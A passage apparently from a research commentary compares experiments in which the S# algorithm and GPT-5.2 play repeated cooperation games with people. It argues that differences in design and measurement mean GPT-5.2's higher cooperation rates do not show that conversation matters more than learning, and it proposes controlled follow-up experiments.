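The experiments with GPT-5.2 and S# differ in almost every respect, so GPT-5.2's results don't establish that a machine needs good conversation more than it needs to learn.

| | S# with people | GPT-5.2 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's identity | Hidden | Disclosed as an AI |
| Messages | Fixed list of speech acts | Free text |
| Games | Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Alternator Game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
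| Length | Long enough for S# to change experts | About four rounds per game |
| How the machine adapts | Updates its aspiration level and changes experts | Reads the conversation and history of the current game |
| Measure | Rounds in which both play the Nash solution | Rounds in which the person cooperates |
| Result of adding messages | Mutual cooperation about doubles | People's cooperation rises from 49% to 84% |

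The difference in measures is enough to prevent a direct comparison. If one player cooperates in 84 per cent of rounds and the other independently cooperates in 90 per cent, both cooperate in only about 76 per cent. GPT-5.2's higher figure therefore does not show that it was the better partner.

The experiment shows that a machine can get frequent cooperation from people without learning from reward during the game. This is a significant result for the Prisoner's Dilemma with known payoffs, a patient partner and an obvious fair plan. In such a game, a tit-for-tat player that announces its rule has a nearly ideal strategy, so there is little left to learn. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the cooperation to an agreed rule and an agent that does what it said it would. They did not test a simple program that announces tit-for-tat in one sentence and then follows it, so they cannot say how much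 GPT-5.2's fluency contributed.

Learning should matter more when the first plan fails. S# then lowers its demands or follows its partner's plan, whereas a language model has to infer from its prompt that it should change its plan. GPT-4's failure to take turns shows that it may recognise a pattern without acting on it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* also found that models adapted more slowly than people when the researchers replaced the partner's strategy mid-game. Such weaknesses have little time to appear in games of about four rounds.

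To isolate the value of learning, researchers could give S# and a fixed strategy the same language model to put their plans into words, then have people play against each in Chicken and the Alternator Game. The two machines would differ only in how they chose their actions. Repeating the experiment with messages restricted to S#'s original list would measure what free conversation adds. The comparison could also include models trained on such games by reinforcement learning.
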